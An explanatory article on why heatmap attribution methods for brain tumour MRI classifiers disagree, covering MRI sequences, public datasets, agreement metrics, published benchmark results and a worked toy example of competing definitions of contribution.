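# Why explanation methods in brain tumour MRI often disagree about which image regions matter

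## What does a heatmap of a brain scan claim to show?

Neural networks can classify magnetic resonance images (MRI) of the brain by tumour type, and they do it well on public datasets. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) trained six networks of different designs to distinguish between three kinds of tumour and scans with no tumour, and each classified about 95% of the test images correctly. Such a network outputs a label and a few numbers, but no reason for the label. To supply one, researchers use an attribution method, which gives each part of an image a number for its contribution to the network's output. A heatmap shows these numbers as colours laid over the scan.

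The many attribution methods often disagree. In *Explainability of deep neural networks for MRI analysis of brain tumors*, Zeineldin, Karar and colleagues (2022) ran seven of them on the same scans and the same network, which graded gliomas (tumours that grow from the brain's supporting cells). One method produced noisy speckle, several traced fine detail across the image, and one gave a smooth patch.

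### What MRI shows of a tumour

An MRI examination produces several types of image of the same brain, called sequences, and each shows different tissue more clearly. Research on brain tumours often uses four: T1; contrast-enhanced T1, recorded after an injection containing the metal gadolinium; T2; and FLAIR, which is similar to T2 except that the fluid in and around the brain appears dark.

A glioblastoma, the most aggressive common glioma, typically appears layered on MRI. Its edge is bright on contrast-enhanced T1 because the tumour damages the barrier between blood and brain, letting gadolinium leak out, as the review *Advanced Imaging Techniques for Newly Diagnosed and Recurrent Gliomas* explains. Inside this enhancing rim there is often a core of dead tissue (the necrotic core), which stays dark on T1. The swelling (oedema) around the rim is bright on T2 and FLAIR. No single sequence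 shows everything, so heatmaps over T1 and FLAIR images of the same brain cover features that look quite different.

The swelling also makes it hard to say where the tumour ends, because tumour cells spread into it. According to *Peritumoral brain zone in glioblastoma*, a review of that border region, T2 images cannot separate ordinary swelling from swelling that the tumour cells cause. This affects the tumour mask, an expert's outline of the tumour stored as a yes or no for each pixel, which researchers routinely use to check heatmaps. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) lists two composite outlines in common use for the same scans: the "tumour core", which excludes the swelling, and the "whole tumour", which includes it. A heatmap centred on the swelling therefore counts as correct only when it is checked against the whole tumour.

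### From scan to class scores

A network receives a scan as a grid of numbers. Asare's networks took single greyscale slices through the head, resized to between 224 and 448 pixels a side. Other networks take the whole volume. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh trained a network to separate lower-grade from high-grade gliomas using all four MRI sequences, each 240 by 240 by 155 points, or nearly 36 million numbers per patient in total. The first layer of that network combines the four sequences into weighted sums, so an attribution method that works on later layers cannot show which sequence a contribution came from.

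Layer after layer, the network turns these numbers into more abstract ones, until the last layer gives one number per class. This is the class score, also called a logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the scores $z$ into probabilities $p$ that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the scores are 4 for glioma, 2 for meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain), 1 for pituitary tumour and 0 for no tumour. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. Adding 2 to all four scores does not change the probabilities. Lowering only the meningioma score from 2 to 0 raises the probability of glioma to 92%, even though the glioma score stays the same.

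A region of the scan can therefore raise either the glioma score or the probability of glioma without raising the other. An attribution method has to target one of these outputs, so a heatmap that explains the score may differ from one that explains the probability without either being wrong.

### Three families of attribution methods

*Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) describes the usual colour scheme, in which red marks parts of the image that raise the chosen output and blue marks parts that lower it. Many heatmaps instead show only the size of each contribution, or only the positive contributions. The methods that produce heatmaps fall into three families.

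Gradient methods measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The plain gradient measures this once, at the scan. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, a reference image that stands for "no information" and is often plain black. It measures the response at many points along a path of blended images from the baseline to the scan, then adds up the results.

Activation methods build a heatmap from values computed inside the network. Grad-CAM, the best known, takes the grid of values from a late layer, weights them by their influence on the chosen class, and enlarges the resulting coarse map to cover the scan. Grad-CAM++ changes the weighting, and EigenCAM extracts the dominant pattern in the layer. Zeineldin and colleagues classify Grad-CAM as a gradient method because it uses gradients to find its weights, while Jin and colleagues put it in a separate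 family. Treating it separately is more useful here because the coarse grid has effects that pixel-level methods do not share.

Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch at a time. LIME hides random combinations of superpixels, which are groups of adjacent, similar pixels treated as one unit, and fits a simple model to the outcomes. RISE also hides random parts, and averages the random masks according to how high the output stayed under each. SHAP divides the output among the parts of the image by a rule from game theory that credits each part with its average contribution across combinations of the others. (Some versions of SHAP use gradients as a short cut, so the family borders are loose.)

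Perturbation methods are slow because every altered image needs its own pass through the network. On the glioma network of Jin and colleagues, Grad-CAM took 0.6 seconds per heatmap on average and the plain gradient took under 2 seconds. Occlusion took more than 16 minutes, and a sampling method for the game-theoretic rule took over half an hour.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People judge heatmaps by two different standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the network actually used, and plausibility is how well it matches what a medical expert expects to see highlighted. Jin and colleagues argue that neither human ratings nor expert outlines can measure faithfulness, because the experts do not know what happened inside the network.

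Suppose most of the meningioma scans in a training set came from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a faint bright band along the edge of every image. A network can learn to predict meningioma from the band, and it will do well on test images from the same source. The band is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a dataset without being a sign of the disease. On a new scan with the band, a faithful heatmap highlights the band. This heatmap correctly shows what the network used, though a radiologist will call it wrong because the band is medically irrelevant. An attribution method that tends to highlight anything bright and compact would mark the tumour instead, and the radiologist would approve the heatmap without discovering that the network relies on the band.

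Published work often treats a plausible heatmap as evidence of what the network relies on. *Explainable and CPU-Efficient Brain Tumor Classification from MRI Using Two-Phase EfficientNetB3 Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows Grad-CAM heatmaps for one correctly classified scan per class, finds heat on the tumours, and concludes that the network has learned anatomy and not artefacts. *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumour Classification* (2026) reads its heatmaps the same way, and takes even diffuse, faint heat on scans without a tumour as a sign that the network recognises the absence of disease. That heat could equally well come from a network that relied on the overall brightness of images from a particular source. Asare states that a plausible heatmap is no evidence that a network relies on the tumour. In *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence*,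 a review of 146 studies of brain tumour MRI, Uthra and Sivashankari (2026) found that after-the-fact pictures such as Grad-CAM dominate and that quantitative checks of their reliability remain limited.

Jin and colleagues showed heatmaps to six neurosurgeons and noticed that the surgeons also tended to assume the heatmap was completely faithful, so they accepted or rejected the network's suggestion according to how sensible the highlighted area looked. One surgeon gave a heatmap 75 out of 100 because it highlighted the tumour very well on FLAIR but should have put the weight on contrast-enhanced T1. That is a fair account of how surgeons read scans (according to another comment, 90% of reading time goes to contrast-enhanced T1), but if the network did draw mostly on FLAIR, the heatmap lost points for being accurate. The six surgeons also agreed little with one another, as their ratings scored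 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

An expert's expectation can also be too narrow. In *Enhanced Performance of Brain Tumor Classification via Tumor Region Augmentation and Partition*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2015) classified tumours from the tissue inside a radiologist's outline, then widened the outline by 8 pixels, about 4 millimetres. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 82.3% with the simplest description of the tissue, and from 83.5% to 88.2% with the most elaborate. The surroundings help identify the tumour type because meningiomas usually sit against the skull, gliomas typically involve white matter, and pituitary tumours lie near the point where the optic nerves cross. A heatmap that highlights the area just outside the tumour mask may therefore be faithful and medically sensible, but any comparison with the mask will count that area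 as a miss.

Judging plausibility is still useful. Singh and colleagues warn that experts may favour heatmaps that match their expectations over those that explain the network, but they want expert ratings as part of development because doctors have to be willing to use the result. An implausible heatmap is also valuable once there are good grounds to think it faithful, because it shows that the network is relying on the band at the edge of the image. Jin and colleagues therefore put the test of faithfulness first.

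### The image collections

Most of the evidence on brain tumours comes from a handful of public collections, and the contents of each limit what researchers can learn from a heatmap study that uses it.

Cheng and colleagues assembled the Figshare set at two Chinese hospitals between 2005 and 2010. It has 3,064 contrast-enhanced T1 slices from 233 patients, with 1,426 of glioma, 930 of pituitary tumour and 708 of meningioma. Three radiologists drew the tumour borders, so every slice has a mask. The set includes no scans without a tumour.

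The Kaggle four-class composite adds the missing no-tumour class. It merges the Figshare set with two others, SARTAJ and Br35H, and the release that Asare used holds 7,216 images in mixed sequences and viewing planes. Nearly all the images without a tumour come from Br35H, so a model could learn to recognise that dataset rather than the absence of a tumour. Asare could recover properly aligned masks for only 165 of the 1,600 test images.

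BraTS, the dataset for a yearly competition in outlining gliomas, includes all four MRI sequences for every patient. *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification* (Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues, 2021) describes an edition with 2,040 patients. Three algorithms drafted the tumour masks, volunteer neuroradiologists corrected them, and senior colleagues approved the result. The organisers strip the skull from every scan, which removes one possible source of misleading cues. By 2025 the collection had grown to 2,877 cases, some scanned after treatment.

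The Cancer Imaging Archive hosts TCGA-LGG, a collection of scans from 199 participants with lower-grade gliomas. Most of the scans come from routine care at several institutions with different scanners, and the archive links them to genetic data on the same tumours. In *Association of genomic subtypes of lower-grade gliomas with shape features*, Buda, Saha and Mazurowski (2019) used a neural network to outline the tumours of 110 patients from this collection.

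### Why it matters when heatmaps disagree

Two explanation methods can produce different heatmaps for the same scan, network and prediction of glioma. One might highlight the enhancing rim, while the other highlights a patch of swelling some distance away and not the rim. At most one of these heatmaps can be a complete account of what the network used, and possibly neither is. The network may have used both regions, with each method detecting only one of them, or it may have used something that neither heatmap marks.

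Two heatmaps that disagree can both be correct if they measure different things. One may show where a slight change in brightness would move the model's score, while the other shows how much the score would fall if a region were removed. When the signs of a tumour are overwhelming, slightly changing any one of them may not affect the score, even though removing them all would reverse the prediction. Red over a tumour looks the same whichever method produced it, so the image alone doesn't show which of these was measured.

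A surgeon who sees only one of these heatmaps won't know that the other exists. The six surgeons in the study by Jin and colleagues tended to go by how sensible the highlighted area looked. A surgeon who does the same may take or reject the network's advice depending on which attribution method the software uses.

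## How far apart are heatmaps of the same scan?

Seven heatmaps side by side, like those of Zeineldin and colleagues, show that attribution methods differ but not by how much. Researchers measure the difference either by comparing two heatmaps directly or by scoring each heatmap against the tumour mask and comparing the scores. Most work on brain tumours uses the mask, which is easier to relate to medicine but can miss a lot of disagreement.

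### Comparing two heatmaps directly

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) turned data scientists' descriptions of disagreement into formulas. The formulas use the order of the attributions and sometimes their sign, but not their exact size, because each method has its own scale. For example, LIME's numbers are the weights of a simple model, while SHAP's are shares of the output.

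Feature agreement takes the $k$ parts of the image with the largest attributions in heatmap $A$, does the same for heatmap $B$, and gives the share that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{agreement}(A,B,k)=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Two heatmaps of pure noise would share about 20% of their hottest 20% of pixels, so an overlap score of 0.2 at that threshold is no better than chance.

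Rank correlation uses the whole image. It ranks all $n$ parts from hottest to coldest in each heatmap, then takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each part. If there are no ties, the formula is

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Because rank correlation counts every pixel equally, it can overstate the agreement between heatmaps of brain scans, which have a lot of empty background. Suppose the background fills half of the image and both heatmaps rank every background pixel below every brain pixel, but are otherwise unrelated. Their rank correlation over the whole image is still 0.75, and it rises to 0.86 if all the background values are exactly zero. A high correlation may therefore mean only that both methods gave the background low values.

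Measured agreement also depends on whether heatmaps are compared by superpixel or by pixel. Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to a network that recognises objects in ordinary photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) scored the same superpixels and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored each pixel and had a rank correlation of 0.001. Two heatmaps that mark the same area but differ in fine detail within it will match well by superpixel and badly by pixel. That can't be the whole explanation here, since the two pairs also consist of different methods. Pixel-level methods can agree or disagree among themselves. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), which concerns brain MRI but not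 tumours, Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.96 or more with a closely related method and, in one model, at −0.35 with the plain gradient.

### Comparing each heatmap with the tumour mask

The pointing game is the simplest of the measures that need a mask. It is the share of images in which the heatmap's hottest pixel lies inside the tumour.

The energy ratio uses all of the heat. It is the share of a heatmap's total value that lies inside the mask, divided by the mask's share of the image area:

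$$\text{energy ratio}=\frac{\sum_x A(x)M(x)\,/\,\sum_x A(x)}{\sum_x M(x)\,/\,N}$$

Here $A(x)$ is the attribution at pixel $x$ (zero or more), $M(x)$ is 1 inside the tumour and 0 outside, and $N$ is the number of pixels. A uniform heatmap scores 1, so 1 is chance level.

Intersection over union (IoU) requires a region with a definite edge, so researchers first reduce the heatmap to a hot region, such as the hottest 20% of its pixels. IoU is the area where the hot region and the tumour overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The Dice score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and Dice is higher whenever the overlap is partial.

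All of these mask scores measure plausibility, so a high score doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful. The gap between two heatmaps' scores does set a lower limit on how much they disagree. If one heatmap has 11% of its heat in the tumour and another has 1%, at least 10% of the heat must be in different places. Heatmaps with equal scores can still disagree, because both can put 5% of their heat in the tumour but the other 95% on opposite sides of the brain.

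### Six networks, six methods

Asare gives the most detailed figures. It applied Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, EigenCAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion to each of its six networks. EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny are convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other four are transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Any two networks gave the same label to more than 95% of the test images, so differences in their predictions explain little of the disagreement between heatmaps.

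In the 165 test images with masks, the tumour filled 1.6% of the image on average, roughly a square 28 pixels wide on a heatmap 224 pixels wide. The table gives the energy ratio for every combination of network and method. The Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and EigenCAM figures come from all 165 images, the Integrated Gradients and occlusion figures from 40, and the LIME figures from 20.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | EigenCAM | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Occlusion |
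|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.77 | 2.12 | 2.37 | 3.03 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 5.82 | 4.85 | 3.58 | 2.31 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Swin-V2-S | 3.40 | 0.33 | 2.48 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| ViT-L/16 | 3.66 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 1.87 | 1.98 | 2.50 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.48 | 0.51 | 2.65 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 3.97 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.56 | 2.99 | 1.88 |

Even closely related methods can differ tenfold in how much heat they place in the tumour. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use the same layer of the network and differ only in how they weight its values. On Swin-V2-S, Grad-CAM placed 3.4 times as much heat in the tumour as expected by chance, while Grad-CAM++ placed a third as much as expected by chance. On ViT-L/16 the order reverses, and Grad-CAM++ has the highest score in the table. On EfficientNetV2-M the three activation methods score almost the same, so a researcher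 who had tried only that network would reasonably conclude that the choice between them hardly matters.

The ratios for Integrated Gradients and LIME vary much less from network to network, ranging only from 1.4 to 3.0. Compared with the activation methods, these two methods therefore make the two convolutional networks look less focused on the tumour and MedSigLIP-448 look more focused.

Asare ran occlusion and Grad-CAM on the same 40 images, so the two methods can be compared directly. For occlusion, Asare blanked one patch of a 14 by 14 grid at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. On DINOv2-L, 8.5% of the occlusion heat was in the tumour, compared with only 1.3% of the Grad-CAM heat. On EfficientNetV2-M, the Grad-CAM share was higher, at 11.0% compared with 6.5% for occlusion. DINOv2-L therefore ranks as the most tumour-focused of the six networks by occlusion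 but the least by Grad-CAM. Across all six, the rank correlation between the two methods is −0.31. Six networks are too few to show a real reversal, but there is no sign that the methods agree on which network relies most on the tumour.

Only 40% of the Grad-CAM heat for DINOv2-L fell inside the brain, and about 41% lay in the outer tenth of the image. Blacking out everything outside the brain lowered the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, although someone who saw only these heatmaps would suspect that it relied on the image margins.

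Asare reports no correlations between methods, so the pixel-by-pixel match between any two of these heatmaps is unknown. The samples for the slower methods are also small. LIME's hottest point missed the tumour in all 20 images for four of the networks, but a method that hits the tumour 14% of the time would still miss it in 20 images out of 20 about 5% of the time. LIME also gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so its hottest point depends on which of the tied pixels the software picks. The gaps among the three activation methods, and between Grad-CAM and occlusion, are more reliable because each of those comparisons tests the methods on the same images.

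Two further limits apply to the whole table. Asare trained each network once, so nobody knows how much the ratios would change if the same design were trained again. Only 6 of the 165 images have neither a near-duplicate nor another image from the same patient in the training data, so the heatmaps may look different on scans from new patients.

### A score with a ceiling of 0.08

By IoU, all of Asare's heatmaps look hopeless. The best score is 0.076, where 1 would be perfect. But the hot region in this test is always 20% of the image, and the average tumour is 1.6% of it. In the best possible case the whole tumour lies inside the hot region. The overlap is then the tumour itself, and the combined area is the hot region, so

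$$\text{IoU}_{\max}=\frac{\text{tumour area}}{\text{hot area}}=\frac{1.6\%}{20\%}=0.08$$

The maximum score is proportional to tumour size, so the average maximum over many images equals the maximum for a tumour of average size. EfficientNetV2-M scored 0.076 with Grad-CAM, about 95% of that maximum. Its hot regions contained nearly all of the tumour tissue. Hot regions placed at random would score about 0.015.

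Yet the hottest pixel of the same heatmaps fell inside the tumour in only 13.9% of images (23 of 165). Although the energy ratio was 5.25, more than 91% of the heat was outside the tumour. These results are compatible because the hot region is about twelve times the size of the tumour and covers it, but usually peaks beside it. That may be good enough for a radiologist who wants a prompt to look at one part of the brain, but it doesn't help determine whether the network used the tumour or the tissue next to it.

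ViT-L/16 with Grad-CAM++ shows the reverse pattern. It has the best energy ratio in the study, and its peak falls on the tumour in 21% of images, but its IoU is 0.019, barely above chance. This could happen if the heat sits tightly on the tumour in about a fifth of the images and misses it in the rest. Grad-CAM on EfficientNetV2-M has four times the IoU of Grad-CAM++ on ViT-L/16 but scores worse on both of the other measures.

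The ceiling also distorts comparisons between methods. The tumours in the smaller samples happened to be larger, at 2.1% of the image for Integrated Gradients and 2.0% for LIME, which raises the ceilings to about 0.105 and 0.10. LIME on MedSigLIP-448 scored 0.070, close to the 0.076 of Grad-CAM on EfficientNetV2-M, but LIME reached only 70% of its ceiling while Grad-CAM reached 95%.

### Five tools on one network

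Blake, Chockler and colleagues (*MRxaI*, 2023) let the size of the hot region vary. They used scans that Buda and colleagues had studied, from 110 patients with lower-grade glioma, and a network that classifies each slice as showing a tumour or not, with about 91% accuracy. A radiologist found a tumour in 1,370 of the 3,929 slices. The network missed 118 of these, leaving 1,252 correct detections to explain.

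The five tools were LIME, RISE, SHAP, Grad-CAM and ReX. ReX is a perturbation method that searches for a small region that preserves the network's prediction when the rest of the image is masked. LIME and ReX output a region with a defined boundary. For the other three, Blake and colleagues gave the network only the hottest pixels and added the next hottest until it predicted a tumour. They then compared each region with the radiologist's outline.

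| Tool | Dice | Penalised Dice | Separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.6 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 0.33 | 12.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.41 | 9.1 |
| ReX | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.5 |

The average Dice score of the best tool is four times that of the worst, on the same network and the same slices. The scores also varied widely from slice to slice, with standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.22. Blake and colleagues devised penalised Dice, which averages the ordinary Dice score with scores for how close the centres of the regions are and how similar their sizes are. LIME drops from fourth place on ordinary Dice to last on penalised Dice. SHAP's regions overlap the tumour better than LIME's, but they come in twelve pieces on average, and a doctor would have to check every piece.

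According to Blake and colleagues, the pixels that each tool picked were enough for the network to report a tumour. Quite different regions of the same slice could therefore each produce the same answer, partly because this particular network reports a tumour very readily. This means two tools can find different regions and both be right. Blake and colleagues' conclusion that the conflicts can only be an artefact of the tools therefore doesn't follow from the fact that all five examined the same network. A region that is enough on its own also needn't be the one whose removal would weaken the prediction most.

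There are also reasons to be careful with the ranking. ReX is the work of Chockler, who co-wrote the study, and the procedure for turning the other heatmaps into regions resembles ReX's own. Blake and colleagues set a budget of 2,000 altered images for tools that needed one, but otherwise used default settings, most of which come from work on ordinary photographs. Better settings might bring the tools closer together. The scores also can't be compared with Asare's, because with a hot region of 20% and a tumour of 1.6%, even a perfect heatmap would have a Dice score of only 0.15.

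A much smaller example suggests that explanation methods disagree more when the network performs poorly. Park and Kim (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Neural Networks for Brain Tumor Detection*, applied LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to three networks and showed the results for one glioma scan, with the tumour on the right of the image. For the two networks that classified the scan correctly, all three methods highlighted the right side. The third network, an EfficientNet with an accuracy of 58.7%, misclassified the scan as "no tumour". For this network, LIME highlighted the left side, SHAP the outer part of the brain, and Grad-CAM an area outside the brain.

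Park and Kim suggest that no region helped this network much, because its guess was wrong and its probability low. But their LIME heatmap explains the class the network chose, here "no tumour". A scan has no obvious place where a network should find the absence of a tumour, so it is not surprising that the heatmap highlights areas away from the tumour. The example is a single scan that combines a weak network, a wrong answer and a different class, but it does show how far apart three methods can be.

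### Studies that report agreement

Other researchers have found that attribution methods largely agree on brain tumours. How they checked matters a great deal.

Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM, a variant that uses no gradients. In sample scans of three tumour types, they found that all three methods concentrated on plausible regions that broadly matched the tumour. The methods differed more clearly in their average Dice scores, which were 0.384 for Grad-CAM++, 0.248 for Grad-CAM and 0.236 for ScoreCAM.

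Several features of this study make agreement more likely. The methods all belong to one family and use the same layer. Nguezet and colleagues also trained the network to outline the tumour as well as classify it, which encourages it to represent the tumour's location in a way that training for classification alone does not. They chose a separate cut-off for each heatmap, keeping between the hottest 3% and 30% of pixels, depending on which best matched the tumour mask. A doctor with a new scan has no mask to tune against, so the Dice scores are closer to an upper limit than to ordinary performance. Even so, the choice between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ changed the overlap by half.

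Two studies of Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP reach opposite conclusions. *Empirical Evaluation of Post Hoc Interpretability Methods for Clinical Trust* reports strong agreement across four networks because all three methods gave their highest values to the tumour. *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification* reports that Grad-CAM highlighted a compact area on the tumour, while LIME and SHAP often highlighted scattered tissue outside it. The second study therefore prefers Grad-CAM, although deleting the regions highlighted by LIME reduced the network's output slightly more. Highlighting the tumour is a loose standard for agreement, since two heatmaps can both meet it when one marks the enhancing rim and the other marks the dead core.

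The choice of examples can hide disagreement too. *A Robust ConvNeXt-Based Framework for Efficient, Generalizable, and Explainable Brain Tumor Classification* shows Grad-CAM++ next to a gradient version of SHAP for each class in three datasets. According to the paper, the examples are meant to illustrate consistent behaviour rather than outliers. Such examples can show that the two methods sometimes agree, but not how often.

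*Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* (Hassan, Hathah and colleagues, 2026) measured the agreement between two methods directly. The researchers trained a convolutional network on 253 images to detect whether a scan showed a tumour, and tested it on 3,000 scans from the Br35H dataset. For 200 of those scans, half of them with a tumour, they computed the rank correlation between the Grad-CAM heatmap and an occlusion heatmap. It averaged 0.82 for one class and 0.84 for the other, with standard deviations of about 0.05.

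This is the best evidence of agreement among these studies, because it comes from a fair number of scans and compares methods from two families. But it fits poorly with Asare's results for DINOv2-L, where the same two methods placed very different shares of their heat in the tumour. Differences between the networks may explain some of this mismatch. Hassan and colleagues used a convolutional network, while DINOv2-L is one of three transformers in Asare's study for which Grad-CAM placed about a third or more of its heat in the outer tenth of the image. For Asare's two convolutional networks and the fourth transformer, Swin-V2-S, that share was less than 4%.

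The empty background may also raise the correlation. Grad-CAM put over 90% of its heat inside the brain on both of Asare's convolutional networks. If the heatmaps of Hassan and colleagues are similar, and if the correlation covers the whole image, then much of a figure like 0.82 could come from both methods assigning little heat to the background. Computing the correlation over brain pixels alone would show whether it does.

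The individual scans that Hassan and colleagues picture have lower correlations between heatmaps than the averages. The correlation is 0.54 for a tumour scan from their smaller collection and 0.74 for a scan without a tumour. They still describe the tumour scan's two heatmaps as a close match. They also ran Integrated Gradients, which works pixel by pixel, on the same scans. They found it consistent with Grad-CAM, which works on a coarse grid, but they judged this by eye and did not measure the agreement.

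## Why do exact calculations give different answers?

Attribution methods disagree even when every calculation is exact, because they define "contribution" differently. These definitions give the same numbers only for very simple networks. Some methods also approximate, for example by sampling a few thousand altered images out of billions, so heatmaps may also differ because of calculation error.

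### One score and two regions

A made-up network with two inputs is enough to show this. Let $a$ be the strength of the signal from the enhancing rim of a tumour, and $b$ the strength of the signal from the swelling around it. The glioma score is

$$f(a,b)=\min(1,\;a+b)$$

The network adds the two signals together, but the score stops rising at 1. In the scan to be explained, $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, so the signals add up to 1.5 and the score is 1. The reference is zero for both regions, which stands for "nothing there". (What "nothing" should look like in a real scan is far from obvious, and the choice changes the results.)

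With neither region present, the score is 0. The swelling alone gives 0.5, the rim alone gives 1, and both together also give 1.

Real networks contain ceilings like this one. Many of their units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative input into zero. The ceiling can be written with a ReLU, because $\min(1,h)$ equals $1-\text{ReLU}(1-h)$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses almost the same network, with both signals at 1, to show where some methods fail.

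### Five definitions of contribution

In the formulas below, $x$ is the scan, $x'$ is the reference image, and $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are their values at part $i$, which may be a pixel or a region. The output to be explained is $f$. Pairs of results list the rim first and the swelling second.

The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one part:

$$\text{gradient}_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

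The gradient measures how fast the score would change if one part of the input changed very slightly. The two signals add up to 1.5, so making either one slightly weaker or stronger leaves the score at 1. The gradient is therefore (0, 0).

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the part:

$$\text{gradient}\times\text{input}_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The approximation uses the slope at the scan for the whole change from the scan's values to zero. Here that slope is zero, so the result is again (0, 0). This is a bad estimate for the rim, because removing the rim would halve the score.

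Occlusion removes the part and measures what happens:

$$\text{occlusion}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the scan with part $i$ at its reference value and everything else unchanged. Without the rim the score falls from 1 to 0.5, and without the swelling it stays at 1, so occlusion gives (0.5, 0). Occlusion measures how much the score depends on a part when all the other parts are present.

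Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid relying on a single slope. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope over a straight path from the reference to the scan, then multiplies by the distance the part has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the scan, so at $\alpha=0.3$ both signals have 30% of their final strength. The signals add up to $1.5\alpha$, which reaches the ceiling at $\alpha=2/3$. The score's slope with respect to each signal is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each average slope is 2/3. The rim gets $1\times 2/3=2/3$ and the swelling gets $0.5\times 2/3=1/3$. These values divide up the rise in the score as both signals increase together.

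The two credits add up to 1, which is the whole rise in the score. This property is completeness, and it holds for any network with well-behaved slopes:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Occlusion lacks it. Its credits add up to only 0.5 in this example.

The Shapley value brings in the parts one at a time and records how much each one adds when it arrives. It then averages over every possible order of arrival:

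$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f\big(x_{B\cup\{i\}}\big)-f\big(x_{B}\big)\Big]$$

The $n$ parts can arrive in $n!$ orders. For each order $\pi$, $B$ is the set of parts that arrive before part $i$, and $x_B$ is the scan with those parts at their real values and the rest at the reference. If the rim arrives first, it adds 1 and the swelling then adds nothing. If the swelling arrives first, it adds 0.5 and the rim adds the remaining 0.5. The averages are 0.75 for the rim and 0.25 for the swelling, which again add up to 1.

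Five exact calculations on one network and one scan have now given four different answers.

### The network affects how far apart the answers are

The table adds two variations. The first has a fainter rim, with $a=0.4$, and is otherwise unchanged. The second uses the original scan, but the network needs both signs, and its score is the weaker of the two signals, $\min(a,b)$.

| Method | Original example | Fainter rim | Network that needs both |
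|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Occlusion | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.4, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Shapley value | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

With the fainter rim, the signals add up to 0.9, which is below the ceiling. The network is then a plain sum, and four of the five methods agree exactly. The gradient still differs because it gives the effect per unit of signal, while the others give the effect of the whole signal.

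When the network needs both signs, removing either one reduces the score to zero. Occlusion therefore credits each region with the full 0.5, so the credits add up to twice the score. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the swelling, because it is the weaker signal at every point on the path and so alone determines the score. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these last two methods on a function of this kind and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

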